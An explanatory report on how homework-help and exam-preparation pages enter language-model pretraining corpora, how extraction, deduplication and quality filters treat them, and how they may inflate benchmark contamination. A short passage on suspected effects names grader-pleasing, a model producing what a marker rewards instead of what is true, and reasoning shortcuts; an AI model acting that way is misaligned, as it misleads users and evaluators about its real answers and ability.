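# Homework-help and exam-preparation text in web crawls and its effect on language models

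## What exam and homework text is and how it enters training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from web pages. Developers collect a body of text called a pretraining corpus, which can contain trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), and train a network to predict each token from the ones before it. This produces a base model, which further training turns into an assistant that follows instructions. A corpus drawn widely from the web contains a lot of exam and homework text, meaning pages for doing or checking schoolwork or preparing for tests.

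Such pages matter because they closely resemble benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models. A practice exam gives a question, four options and an answer letter in a fixed order, and so do many benchmarks. Training on these pages might teach a model facts and methods, but it might also teach it to write like an answer key or to guess from the layout of a question.

### Kinds of page

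The pages differ most in where the answer appears. A worksheet lists short exercises, and the answer key may be at the bottom of the page, in another file or behind a teacher's login. A solved-question site gives each student's question its own page, with one or more answers underneath. Flashcard sets pair terms with definitions and have almost no connecting prose. Practice tests imitate a real exam, and the more carefully made ones explain why each option is right or wrong. Model-essay banks contain complete answers to essay prompts, sometimes with a grade.

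Past papers are also awkward because schools and exam boards tend to publish them as PDF files, some of them scans, with the mark scheme in a separate file. *EXAMS* (2020), a multilingual set of high-school exam questions, uses text converted from such PDFs, but it includes only the well-formatted ones and leaves out every question that relied on an image. A general web crawl doesn't select its exam papers this carefully.

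Plenty of exam and homework text is publicly available. *Self-Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2021) collected 638,436 distinct multiple-choice questions from freely accessible Chinese exams and mock exams alone.

### A page with its answer missing

Here is an invented page from a solved-question site, after software has turned it into plain text:

```
Home Subjects Ask a question
Log in
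Maths: speed and distance
A train travels 180 km in 2.5 hours. What is its average speed?
Answer
Sign up free to unlock the answer and all the steps
Related questions
A car travels 150 km in 3 hours. What is its average speed?
How long does a 36 km ride take at 12 km/h?
A runner covers 400 m in 50 seconds. What is her speed in km/h?
See more questions
Terms Privacy Help
```

The page poses four questions and answers none. Much of the rest is boilerplate, text that recurs across a site's pages and is not their content. On a more generous site, the sign-up line would give way to a worked solution:

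```
To find the average speed, divide the distance by the time.
Distance = 180 km and time = 2.5 hours.
Speed = 180 ÷ 2.5 = 72 km/h.
Check: 72 × 2.5 = 180, so the answer is 72 km/h.
```

It is uncertain how often real study pages resemble the first version, and the nearest measurements cover more than study pages. For *CCQA*, Huber, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) collected about 130 million question-answer pairs using the tags that sites add to help search engines recognise questions and answers. Only 5.9% of the questions had no answer, but the largest sources included Stack Exchange and travel sites, which have little reason to lock answers.

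Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MAmmoTH2*, studied text closer to schoolwork. They trained a classifier on problems from educational websites, used it to pull 18 million similar documents out of a web crawl, and had a language model look for question-answer pairs. The model found pairs in 30% of the documents, and many of the answers had no explanation. The other 70% must include lessons and irrelevant pages as well as locked questions, so that percentage can't be used to estimate how many answers are missing.

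### From the crawl to the corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has grown since 2007. Its crawler has no accounts on the sites it visits, so it can't collect answers that a site sends only to subscribers. It does collect answers that a site sends to every visitor but blurs on the screen, at least in the page's HTML.

Developers then extract plain text from that code. Common Crawl supplies a text version, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found too many menus in it, and their test models did better on text extracted with a tool called trafilatura. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three tools over the same pages and filtered the results in the same way. Of the pages that passed the filter with at least one tool, only 39% passed with more than one. The tool jusText generally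 drops tables, trafilatura can lose the contents of cells, and resiliparse sometimes runs columns together. An answer key in a table could therefore disappear while the questions, in ordinary paragraphs, remain. Hidden page elements also count as boilerplate, and these may include blurred answers.

Newer pipelines use language models for this. *AICC* (2025) uses a small model to label which parts of a page are content, and an automated judge rated the resulting text better than trafilatura's in 72% of comparisons. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) adds a filter for leftover advertisements, navigation bars and templated lines. Either method might remove the sign-up notice from the invented page, but an answer the site never sent would still be missing. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels each of its 23.6 billion documents for missing content, which would at least let researchers search for such pages.

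Developers next clean the text with rules and remove duplicates, in an order that varies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the fullest open account. The model's developers cleaned first, and their rules cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion. The length limits alone removed 40% of the pool. Many pipelines borrow their thresholds from an earlier corpus, MassiveText. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) sets out the MassiveText rules, which require, for example, that a page have between 50 and 100,000 words and that more than 80% of the words contain a letter. *FineWeb2* (2025) and *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) still use the same length limits.

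Of the two invented pages, these rules keep the locked one and discard the one that has the answer. The locked page has 82 words, of which 90% contain a letter, so it passes both tests. The solved page has the same menus and related questions around it, but 24 of its 111 words are numbers or signs. Only 78% contain a letter, so the page fails. Ten more words of plain prose would be enough for it to pass. The locked page would also fail if extraction stripped the menus and related questions, because fewer than 30 words would remain, which is below the minimum.

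Other rules work on lines. The pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) deletes lines that consist only of digits or of a single word, so a bare "72" or "photosynthesis" can be deleted while its question stays. It discards the whole page if such deletions remove more than 5% of it, so only long pages with few bare answers stay in the data with those answers missing. Penedo and colleagues drop any page on which at least 67% of lines have fewer than 30 characters. That rule would remove an answer key that reads "1. B", "2. D" and so on, but keep a worksheet of full sentences on another page.

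Deduplication could also separate questions from answers. The FineWeb recipe compares pages by their runs of five words. It computes 112 numerical fingerprints per page, in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if any whole group matches. For pages with a similarity of *s*, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 77% at *s* = 0.75 and about 5% at *s* = 0.5. Two study pages that differ only in their question reach 0.75 when their shared template has six times as many five-word runs as the question. Heavy boilerplate could therefore make the pipeline treat thousands of pages with distinct questions as duplicates and keep only one.

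The *Olmo 3* pipeline keeps the most recent page from each group of near-copies, which would favour the locked version if a site once showed its answers and later locked them. It also cuts repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, preserving at least one occurrence. A reading passage that many sites have copied may therefore survive on one page and leave the others with questions about a missing text.

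A quality filter then scores what remains. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, a language model rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings kept pages scoring 3 or more. The *Olmo 3* classifier learned from examples of chat and of questions with explanations. Neither pipeline includes a separate check that a question appears with its answer.

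Mixing sets how often the text left after filtering appears in training. *Olmo 3* sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, gave much more weight to science, mathematics and software, and allowed the best pages to appear up to seven times. An unanswered physics question that scored well would be repeated along with everything else in its group. *Olmo 3* did not sort pages by format, so it could not weight worksheets separately from other pages.

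Exam and homework text can also enter during midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on a smaller, selected mix of data. For *Olmo 3*, midtraining covered 100 billion tokens. About 6% of them came from Reddit-to-Flashcards, a set of multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from Reddit discussions. The developers had kept such material out of the earlier stage, partly because it has an outsized effect on test scores. Synthetic questions normally include their answers, but ordinary web pages made up over a fifth of the mix and could include locked questions.

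### What predicting the next token could teach

At every position in a text, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The loss is calculated the same way whether that token is part of an answer or a menu item.

Suppose that thousands of pages print four options, the word "Answer" and then a letter. Once a model learns this format, it puts nearly all its probability for the letter on A, B, C and D, and its loss there drops. Guessing evenly among the four gives a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, per question. If B were correct 40% of the time and the other letters 20% each, a model that knew only those frequencies would have a loss of 1.33. To get a much lower loss, it has to use the content of the question. *EXAMS* shuffles the options in its questions to remove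 uneven letter frequencies of this kind.

A worked solution makes the prediction easier in a different way, by splitting the calculation into steps. After "180 ÷ 2.5 =", the model can get the next number from one division, whereas with a bare answer key it must do the whole calculation at once. Across many pages with different numbers, learning the steps is a good way to reduce the loss, so the model may learn a method as well as a layout. On the locked page, the words after "Answer" are "Sign up free", so the model can learn at most how people phrase questions and sales notices. This reasoning covers only what would reduce the loss, and experiments are needed to show what models actually learn.

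### The benchmarks and the suspected effects

Five benchmarks recur in the research. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including practice questions for professional exams that students gathered from free websites. Its prompts are laid out like a practice-exam page and end with "Answer:", and the score depends on which of the four letters the model gives the highest probability. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions from grade-school exams. MATH contains high-school competition problems with full solutions. GSM8K's arithmetic word problems resemble homework, but hired writers composed them for the benchmark. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description of everyday events. Because HellaSwag doesn't come from school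 material, it is a useful comparison when scores rise only on exam-like benchmarks.

Researchers suspect four effects, all still hypotheses. The mildest is stylistic. A model trained on answer keys and sample essays may give a bare letter or a stock essay when the user wanted something else. The model may also learn reasoning shortcuts that use surface cues to reach the expected answer without solving the problem. If so, its accuracy should fall when a tester reorders the options or changes an irrelevant detail.

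Grader-pleasing, which means producing what a marker is likely to reward instead of what is true or useful, is harder to test for. Later training with human ratings could cause the same behaviour, so a fair test has to separate its effect from that of exam and homework text. Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is the most concrete of the four. Researchers can search a corpus for the questions and compare a model's scores on those it contains with its scores on new questions of equal difficulty.

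## How much of the web corpora is exam and homework text

Three recent projects have labelled large web corpora page by page, but none has a category for exam and homework text. Judging by their closest categories, its share could be anywhere from a few hundredths of a percent to several percent. Site counts and collections of real exam papers narrow this range only a little. The clearest limit is on mathematics exam and homework text, because mathematics pages of all kinds make up about half a percent of the pages in one large English corpus.

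### What the WebOrganizer labels cover

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) give the fullest published breakdown in *Organize the Web*. They took 1.6 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, applied the RefinedWeb cleaning rules and removed duplicates, which left 200 billion tokens. They used their tool, WebOrganizer, to label each page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, which describe the page's style and purpose. The topic Education & Jobs makes up 5.5% of the corpus. The format Tutorial makes up 3.6%, Truncated 0.9%, Q&A Forum 0.8% and FAQ 0.4%.

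Llama 3.1 405B supplied the original labels. For each sample page, it was given the web address, up to 50,000 characters of text and the 24 categories in random order, and it picked the best match. Running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a classifier with 140 million parameters to imitate it. They trained the classifier first on a million labels from a much smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the 405B model.

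Wettig and colleagues tested the classifier on 10,000 other pages, but scored it only where Llama's confidence in its choice was at least 75%. That left 86% of the pages for topics and 79% for formats. On those pages, the classifier matched Llama's topic 93.5% of the time and its format 91.8%. These figures measure agreement with Llama, and 2% to 3% of Llama's answers changed when the categories were listed in a different order. The figures also exclude the pages whose format was hardest to decide, which could easily include practice tests.

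Classification errors matter most for rare formats. The classifier disagreed with Llama on 8.2% of the pages in the format test. If those errors fell evenly across the 24 formats, each format would wrongly receive about 0.34% of pages. That is small compared with the 22.9% of the corpus that is personal blogs, but nearly as large as the whole FAQ share.

The category definitions are a bigger problem. Education & Jobs covers teaching methods, professional training and academic life. Under the labelling instructions, an educational page about a particular subject belongs in that subject's category, so a maths lesson counts as Science & Technology. Most of the 5.5% is therefore probably about schools and careers, and most homework pages are probably in other categories.

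The formats mix study pages with unrelated material. The Tutorial format includes online courses, but also recipes and home repairs. Q&A Forum covers Quora and Stack Exchange, and Truncated covers pages behind a paywall or login, video descriptions, and image galleries. The table below shows where the written definitions would place some typical study pages, though the classifier may have labeled them differently.

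| Kind of page | Likely topic | Likely format | Format's share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths question with a user's answer | Science & Technology | Q&A Forum | 0.8% |
| The same question with a locked answer | Science & Technology | Truncated or Content Listing | 0.9% or 7.9% |
| Maths lesson with worked examples | Science & Technology | Tutorial | 3.6% |
| History flashcards | History | Structured Data | 2.1% |
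| Model essay on a novel | Literature | Academic Writing or Nonfiction Writing | 2.7% or 6.6% |

The locked page might be classified as Content Listing, because the instructions assign pages with several cut-off articles to that format. The invented train problem in the previous section came with three related questions, so a classifier might treat it as a page of links. Unanswered worksheets and multiple-choice practice tests don't fit any of the 24 formats well.

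### How wide the uncertainty is

Counting only questions and answers about science and mathematics gives a narrow estimate. Science & Technology makes up 4.1% of the corpus and Q&A Forum 0.8%. If topic and format were independent, their overlap would be 0.041 × 0.008, or about 0.03%, which is 66 million of the 200 billion tokens. Counting everything labeled Tutorial, Truncated, Q&A Forum or FAQ gives a broad estimate of 5.7%, or 11.4 billion tokens.

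The second figure is about 170 times the first. Neither is an estimate of the amount of exam and homework text, and they are not strict bounds on it. The smaller figure leaves out all worksheets, flashcards and essays. The larger one includes all recipes but misses the flashcards under Structured Data.

The independence assumption is also shakier than it looks. Across the whole corpus, Wettig and colleagues measured the redundancy between topic and format with normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated labels and 1 for labels that determine each other. They got about 0.10. But that figure is an average, and a single pair can depart from it. For one topic *T* and one format *F*, they used this score:

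log[*p*(*T*,*F*) / (*p*(*T*)*p*(*F*))] / log[1 / *p*(*T*,*F*)]

Here *p*(*T*,*F*) is the share of the corpus that has both labels. A score of 0 means the pair occurs as often as independence predicts. A score of 0.1 for science and Q&A forums would double their overlap to 0.07%, and a score of 0.2 would raise it to about 0.12%. The overlap can't exceed 0.8%, because Q&A forums make up only that share of the corpus.

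A fairly small hand count would rule out one end of the range. In 2,000 random pages, readers should find about 114 study pages if the true share is 5.7%, and probably none, or at most one, if it is 0.03%. Measuring a small share precisely takes far more reading. The standard error of a share *p* estimated from *n* pages is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so if the true share is 0.1%, reducing the standard error to a tenth of that share would take about 100,000 pages.

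Such a count would give a share of pages, whereas the WebOrganizer percentages are shares of tokens. The two could differ a lot for study pages, because many are short. Documents in *Essential-Web v1.0* average about 1,000 tokens, so if question pages of 100 tokens made up 1% of its documents, they would supply only about 0.1% of its text. The share of tokens is probably the better measure for judging the effect on training, since a model learns from each token, but the number of pages is closer to the number of different questions.

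### Finer labels in Essential-Web and propella-1

*Essential-Web v1.0* covers much more text than WebOrganizer, 24 trillion tokens of mostly English pages, and gives every document labels in 12 categories. One of the 12 reuses the WebOrganizer formats. Others should help to separate kinds of study page:

- **Education level** is the background a reader needs, from general audience through high school and undergraduate to graduate or expert.
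- **Reasoning depth** runs from facts with no reasoning to long chains of thought and proofs. A bare answer key should be near the bottom and a worked solution higher up.
- **Missing content** records cut-off text, references to material that isn't on the page, and absent images or tables.

With these labels, a researcher could search for high-school maths pages in question-and-answer format and check how many appear incomplete. The search would still miss a lot of school text. For example, a primary-school worksheet might count as general-audience text because it needs only basic literacy and numeracy. The level label also doesn't identify schoolwork reliably, since a news article about interest rates could be at high-school level even if it has nothing to do with school.

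The label for missing content is also among the least reliable. The developers had Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized language model, label 104.6 million documents, and trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on the results. They compared the small model's labels with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet using a variant of Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

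For education level on random pages, the observed rate of agreement (*P*ₒ) was 98% and the rate expected by chance (*P*ₑ) was 91%, which gave a κ of 0.79. The chance rate was high partly because the labels are so unevenly distributed. κ was 0.87 for reasoning depth, but for missing content it was only 0.48 on random pages and 0.57 on science and technology pages. A count of locked answers based on the missing-content label would therefore need a manual check.

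People may not agree either. Six annotators, in two groups of three, labelled 1,150 of the documents by subject, format, reasoning depth and education level. Average κ between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. Anyone counting exam and homework text by hand would therefore need a precise definition that covers borderline cases, such as a textbook chapter that ends in exercises.

*Essential-Web v1.0* allows a rough upper limit for mathematics. Of its 23.6 billion documents, 116 million (0.49%) have mathematics as their first or second subject label. The developers found that, in the sample of 104.6 million documents, the large model gave a maths label to 98% of the pages from 42 web addresses that people had picked as reliably mathematical. If the small model does about as well, maths homework is unlikely to make up much more than half a percent of the pages.

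The true figure is probably well below that, because the 116 million documents include research discussions, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes. A stricter selection kept 19.8 million documents, or 0.08% of the corpus. It required mathematics as the main subject, high technical correctness, at least basic reasoning, and a format such as Tutorial, Knowledge Article or Q&A Forum. This selection doesn't give a count of homework either, because it includes specialist blogs and excludes answer keys without explanations.

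The ceiling excludes calculations in other school subjects. When the developers labelled FineMath, a collection that another classifier had selected for its mathematical content, only 61.9% of the documents received mathematics as a subject. Much of the rest was physics and economics. A physics problem sheet may be much like a maths one as training data, but the mathematics label would leave it out.

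The third project allows a page to have several types. *PROPELLA-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes small language models that label documents on 18 properties, and it comes with a release of more than three billion sets of labels. Two of its 18 content types are close to schoolwork. "Instructional" covers tutorials, educational content and training materials, and "qa_structured" covers pages with clear questions and answers. A worksheet with solutions could have both types, whereas WebOrganizer forces a choice.

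Both types also include many pages other than exam and homework text. A software guide is instructional, for example, and a shop's FAQ is "qa_structured". Two other properties, whether the content is complete and how much of the page is navigation, might help to find the locked pages. A search could use them to select incomplete question pages that consist mostly of menus.

Idahl and colleagues tested their models against labels from Gemini 3 Pro on 3,000 documents. Their largest model, with four billion parameters, scored 0.779 on a weighted average of several agreement measures, where 1 is perfect. They had no human labels, so they could not rule out that their models and Gemini make the same mistakes.

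### Counting by site

Homework and exam text can be counted by web address, without relying on anyone's categories. A few large companies dominate the study-help business. Brainly users answer each other's homework questions, Quizlet hosts flashcards, Chegg sells worked solutions, and Course Hero and Studocu host notes and past papers that students upload.

*Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides site-level statistics for 96 Common Crawl snapshots and standardised lists of the addresses in three training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX. A researcher could use these to compare each study site's share of the crawl with its share of a corpus and see whether cleaning had increased that share.

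The original RefinedWeb recipe leaves out some high-quality sites, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, so that developers can add them separately. A low count for a site might therefore reflect a deliberate exclusion.

A count of large study sites such as Brainly and Quizlet would also understate the total, because it would miss worksheets on the many small sites run by schools, teachers and exam boards. In their 200-billion-token corpus, Wettig and colleagues found 18,500 sites with more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million with fewer.

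A list of well-known sites can miss most of the documents on a subject. The 42 maths addresses in *Essential-Web v1.0* included large collections such as LibreTexts, Math Is Fun and the mathematics section of Stack Exchange. Together they supplied 16,199 of the 104.6 million sampled documents (about 0.015%), which was only about 3% of the roughly 523,000 maths documents in the sample. Commercial homework sites may have a larger share of their own field because they are built to attract search traffic, but a short list of them still should not be treated as a total.

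### Paywalls and crawler bans

Counting pages by site does not show whether the pages include answers. The locked and solved versions of the train problem would each count as one page from the same site. A paywall therefore leaves the page count unchanged but increases the share of questions without answers.

Sites can publish a robots.txt file that asks automated visitors to stay away from some or all pages, and Common Crawl's crawler follows it. When a site bans the crawler completely, both its questions and its answers disappear from later snapshots. Label surveys can't detect this, because they cover only the pages the crawler collected. The site statistics from Hagar and Bandy might show it as a sudden fall from one snapshot to the next, though a change in what Common Crawl chose to visit could look the same.

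Older snapshots reduce both effects. *Essential-Web v1.0* draws on 101 snapshots from 2013 to 2024. Its developers removed exact copies across all the snapshots, but near-copies only within each one. If a site showed its answers in 2015 and had locked them by 2023, both versions could remain in the corpus. A model would then be trained on the question once with its answer and once without.

The same procedure can inflate the count. A question page often shows different related questions each time it loads, so copies from different snapshots are not identical. Several could be kept as separate documents even though the exercise at the top is the same. The number of distinct questions could then be much smaller than the number of question pages.

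### Exam papers in PDF files

Most web corpora consist of ordinary HTML pages, so they miss past papers that exist only as PDFs. While preparing exam material for blind and visually impaired students, Wilkening (2024), in *ACCSAMS*, searched eight Common Crawl datasets from mid-2022 to the end of 2023 for PDFs with "exam" or the German "klausur" in the web address. Removing false matches such as exam schedules, first by keyword and then by hand, left 1,293 German exams and 900 English ones from 281 sites.

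About 2,200 papers is very few, but the method would miss most of what exists. A file called "paper-2-2019.pdf" has neither keyword in its name, and a mark scheme might not either. The final collection also came mainly from a few fields; in German, the largest were computer science, physics and mathematics. The collection shows that real exam papers reach Common Crawl and gives a minimum count for two languages.

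Corpora made from PDFs are likely to contain a higher share of exam and homework text than corpora of web pages. Idahl and colleagues compared German PDFs from FinePDFs with German web pages from FineWeb2. Their model rated 7.4% of the PDFs as having high educational value, compared with 0.6% of the web pages. FineWeb2 has many more German documents (496 million, compared with 36 million in FinePDFs), so the totals are close, at about 2.7 million highly educational PDFs and 3 million highly educational web pages.

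That rating is for teaching and learning potential in general, so textbooks and lecture notes probably make up many of the highly rated documents. Still, a survey of only web pages would miss nearly half of the highly educational German documents in these two corpora, and past exam papers are more likely than most school material to be among those missed.

Some exam questions become unanswerable when a PDF is converted to text, because the images they refer to are lost. *EXAMS* removed about 17% of its questions because they depended on an image, identifying them by words such as "map", "picture" and "graph". A general PDF corpus has no such step, so it would keep the words "use the graph below" but lose the graph.

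### Chinese exams and other languages

*Self-Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* uses the largest collection considered here, ExamQA, which contains 638,436 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exam sites. The dataset's developers searched the exam titles for subjects in a Chinese national classification and found at least 48 of the 62 main subjects. Only 24.2% of the titles named a subject, so the real coverage is probably wider. Most of the subject questions came from higher education, in fields including programming, journalism and ecology.

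The collection contains little text. A question averages 39.5 characters and has four options averaging 6.7 characters each, for a total of about 66 characters. The whole set comes to 42 million characters, which at one token per character would make up about 0.004% of a trillion-token corpus.

The web must contain more exam and homework text than the dataset does, since the dataset excludes essay questions, questions with several correct answers and reading-comprehension tests. It also keeps only one copy of each question, without the rest of the page. The developers expected a web search for a question to return other copies of it, and discarded any search result that contained more than one of the answer options.

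One result that they kept repeats a question about monetary policy, asks for help with the correct answer and analysis, and offers a reward of zero "answer beans". The search engine's excerpt ends after a partly hidden username, a date and the word "View", so it is unclear whether the full page gave an answer. Most of the excerpt is neither question nor explanation.

Other Chinese exam pages come with detailed explanations. *Chinese Open Instruction Generalist* (2023) uses questions from school and university entrance exams and the civil service exam. Annotators separated each question from its answer and analysis so that models could learn from the reasoning. The main subjects were Chinese, English, politics, biology, history and geology. Very few questions were in mathematics, physics or chemistry, because the symbols were hard to annotate. This selection can't show how common such explanations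 are across Chinese exam sites, or how often they accompany a calculation.

Neither collection is published with the size of the crawl it came from, so neither can be used to calculate a share of Chinese web text. Using the English shares instead would be risky because the mix of content types can vary by language. Idahl and colleagues found such variation when they labelled FineWeb2 text in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish, although all six languages had gone through the same pipeline.

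In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) applied the WebOrganizer categories to the Romanian part of FineWeb2 and compared it with English FineWeb. The English text had proportionally more Education & Jobs pages, and the Romanian text had proportionally more about finance, health and politics. Part of the gap could come from the labelling, because they used their own classifier for Romanian and the original one for English. They also warn that their training examples had too little variety in format. A count of homework pages would need the format label to separate quizzes from lessons, so it would be even less certain for Romanian than for English.

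## What quality filters do to exam-like pages

The WebOrganizer shares in the previous section describe a corpus before quality filtering. Developers usually train on only a small, high-scoring part of such a corpus. Two influential filters for choosing that part are the FineWeb-Edu classifier, from Penedo and colleagues, and the DCLM filter, from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing ways of selecting training data. Both increase the share of question-and-answer pages. In one small test, the DCLM filter also put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5% of documents. There is much less evidence on bare answer keys and locked answers.

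### How the FineWeb-Edu filter works

This filter predicts the rating, from 0 to 5, that a language model would give a web page. Penedo and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct for the ratings, with a prompt that awards a page one point for each criterion it meets. A page earns the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. The third point requires coherent text that introduces concepts from the school curriculum. For the fourth, the page should resemble a textbook chapter or tutorial "offering substantial educational content, including exercises and solutions, with minimal irrelevant information".

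The prompt doesn't mention exercises anywhere else. Because the filter keeps pages that score 3, a page can pass without any exercises or solutions. No criterion covers whether the answers are correct, or whether a page of questions has answers at all. The prompt also focuses on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, because the researchers didn't want the model to favour research abstracts. This focus probably helps primary-school worksheets more than university past papers.

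Rating all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb with such a large model would have cost too much, so the filter uses a small classifier. An existing embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers representing its content, and a linear regression converts those numbers into a score. The pipeline rounds the score, so a page with a predicted score of 2.6 counts as a 3 and stays. About 1.3 trillion tokens, or 9% of FineWeb, pass the filter.

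The classifier makes a fair number of mistakes. On 50,000 held-out pages, it reached an F1 score of 82% at the threshold of 3. F1 combines precision, the share of pages the classifier kept that Llama also rated 3 or higher, and recall, the share of pages Llama rated 3 or higher that the classifier kept. If the two were equal, Llama would have rated nearly one in five of the kept pages below 3.

### How the DCLM filter works

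The DCLM filter is simpler. It uses a program called fastText, trained to tell 200,000 examples of wanted text from 200,000 random web pages. Half of the wanted examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses, mostly from conversations with GPT-4. The rest came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each Reddit example joined a question to its highest-scoring answer, which needed a score of at least 5. The wanted examples therefore had answers as well as questions.

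In effect, fastText learns a weight for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. To score a page, it averages these weights and converts the average *z* into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The developers keep the tenth of documents with the highest probabilities.

Because of the averaging, the order of the text hardly matters. Shuffling the lines of a page would change only the word pairs at the line breaks. The filter therefore can't detect whether an answer is right or even belongs to the question above it. On the locked version of the invented train page, 51 of the 82 words belong to the four questions. If phrases such as "what is" and "how long" have high weights, the page could score well without any answers.

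### How the filters change the mix

Wettig and colleagues scored their 200 billion tokens with both filters and kept the 30 billion that ranked highest under each. The table shows the percentages before and after filtering for the categories most relevant to study pages, with the change as a multiple of the original share.

| Category | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
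| Q&A Forum | 0.8% | 1.2% (1.5×) | 2.6% (3.2×) |
| FAQ | 0.4% | 0.5% (1.3×) | 0.9% (2.4×) |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 6.7% (1.9×) | 5.1% (1.4×) |
| Structured Data | 2.1% | 2.8% (1.3×) | 1.8% (0.9×) |
| Truncated | 0.9% | 0.6% (0.7×) | 0.2% (0.3×) |
| Content Listing | 7.9% | 5.2% (0.7×) | 1.6% (0.2×) |
| Education & Jobs | 5.5% | 8.7% (1.6×) | 3.5% (0.6×) |
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 15.8% (3.8×) | 8.4% (2.0×) |

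These shares are of a filtered corpus that keeps only 15% of the tokens, so even a category that triples its share loses more than half its text. The fraction of a category that survives is 15% times the ratof its new share to its old one. About 22% of Q&A forum text survives under FineWeb-Edu and 48% under DCLM, compared with about 10% and 4% of Truncated text. Locked study pages may well fare just as badly, but the Truncated category also includes video descriptions and image galleries, which could account for much of the loss.

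The share of Education & Jobs pages rises under the FineWeb-Edu filter and falls under the other. The rise is unsurprising, because the FineWeb-Edu prompt is for rating how useful a page would be for teaching. Penedo and colleagues found a similar rise when they grouped 50,000 pages from FineWeb and 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu by topic. Neither change is a good measure of how the filters affect homework pages, most of which are probably in other categories.

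The previous section's narrow estimate, which covers only science and mathematics pages in question-and-answer format, was 0.03% of the corpus. After filtering, it rises to 0.19% for FineWeb-Edu and 0.22% for DCLM. The broad estimate, which adds up the Tutorial, Truncated, Q&A Forum and FAQ categories, rises from 5.7% to 9.0% for FineWeb-Edu and 8.8% for DCLM.

The narrow figure for DCLM is probably too high. A filter that keeps 15% of the tokens can increase a category's share by a factor of at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7. The estimate implies an increase of almost exactly that much, which would require the filter to keep nearly every science question page. The calculation also assumes independence, and that assumption is even weaker after filtering than before.

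The labels also don't show which pages a filter favours within a category. When Wettig and colleagues drew random pages in the same topic and format proportions as each filter's output, they recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average benchmark gain but only 35% of DCLM's. The DCLM filter's effect must therefore depend more on which pages it keeps within each category. The table would look the same whether the filter strongly favoured physics answers over travel questions among Q&A forum pages, or the reverse.

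### Benchmark questions among ordinary pages

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test with real benchmark questions in *GAPERON*, their report on a family of French and English language models. They had found exact matches for 24% of MMLU questions in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the makers of *Olmo 3*, compared with 1% for OLMo 1. OLMo 2's data had gone through the DCLM filter, and they wanted to know whether that could explain the increase. They hid 35 benchmark questions among 99,965 documents from FineWeb and ranked all 100,000 documents with four filters.

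Fifteen of the questions came from five MMLU subjects, ranging from anatomy to moral scenarios. Ten came from GSM8K and ten from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Each document contained one question, any answer choices, and the reference solution. The DCLM filter ranked all 25 MMLU and GSM8K questions in the top 5%.

If a filter keeps a fraction *f* of all documents and a fraction *r* of the benchmark questions, the questions become *r*/*f* times as common in the remaining documents. Keeping the top 5% would keep all 25 questions, making them 1/0.05, or 20, times as common. A question that appeared once in 10 million documents would then appear once in 500,000. Because the filter removes other documents but keeps the question, the question would come up 20 times as often in a training run of fixed length.

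In practice, the DCLM filter's developers kept the top 10%, which would make the factor 10. The sample is also small, at 25 questions. Even if only 89% of such questions belonged in the top 5%, all 25 would still have a 5% chance of landing there, and the factor at the 5% cutoff would be about 18. The benchmark questions still did far better than ordinary Q&A forums, which lost about half their text when Wettig and colleagues kept the top 15%.

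The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked the questions high, though less consistently than the DCLM filter. Godey and colleagues suggest that the FineWeb-Edu prompt's emphasis on teaching may favour exam-style questions and step-by-step solutions. They suspect that the DCLM filter favours such text more strongly because its training examples, like benchmarks, pair short questions with direct answers and brief reasoning.

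Their own filter did not noticeably favor the questions. They built it much like FineWeb-Edu's, by training a small classifier on a Llama model's ratings of 500,000 pages, but they used a different prompt, which had the model rate accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness to a general audience. In their view, these broader criteria do not specifically reward the question-and-answer format.

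That explanation is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because the filters differ in their classifiers and training pages as well as in their definition of quality. Rewriting the same 35 questions as ordinary prose and ranking them again would have isolated the effect of the format.

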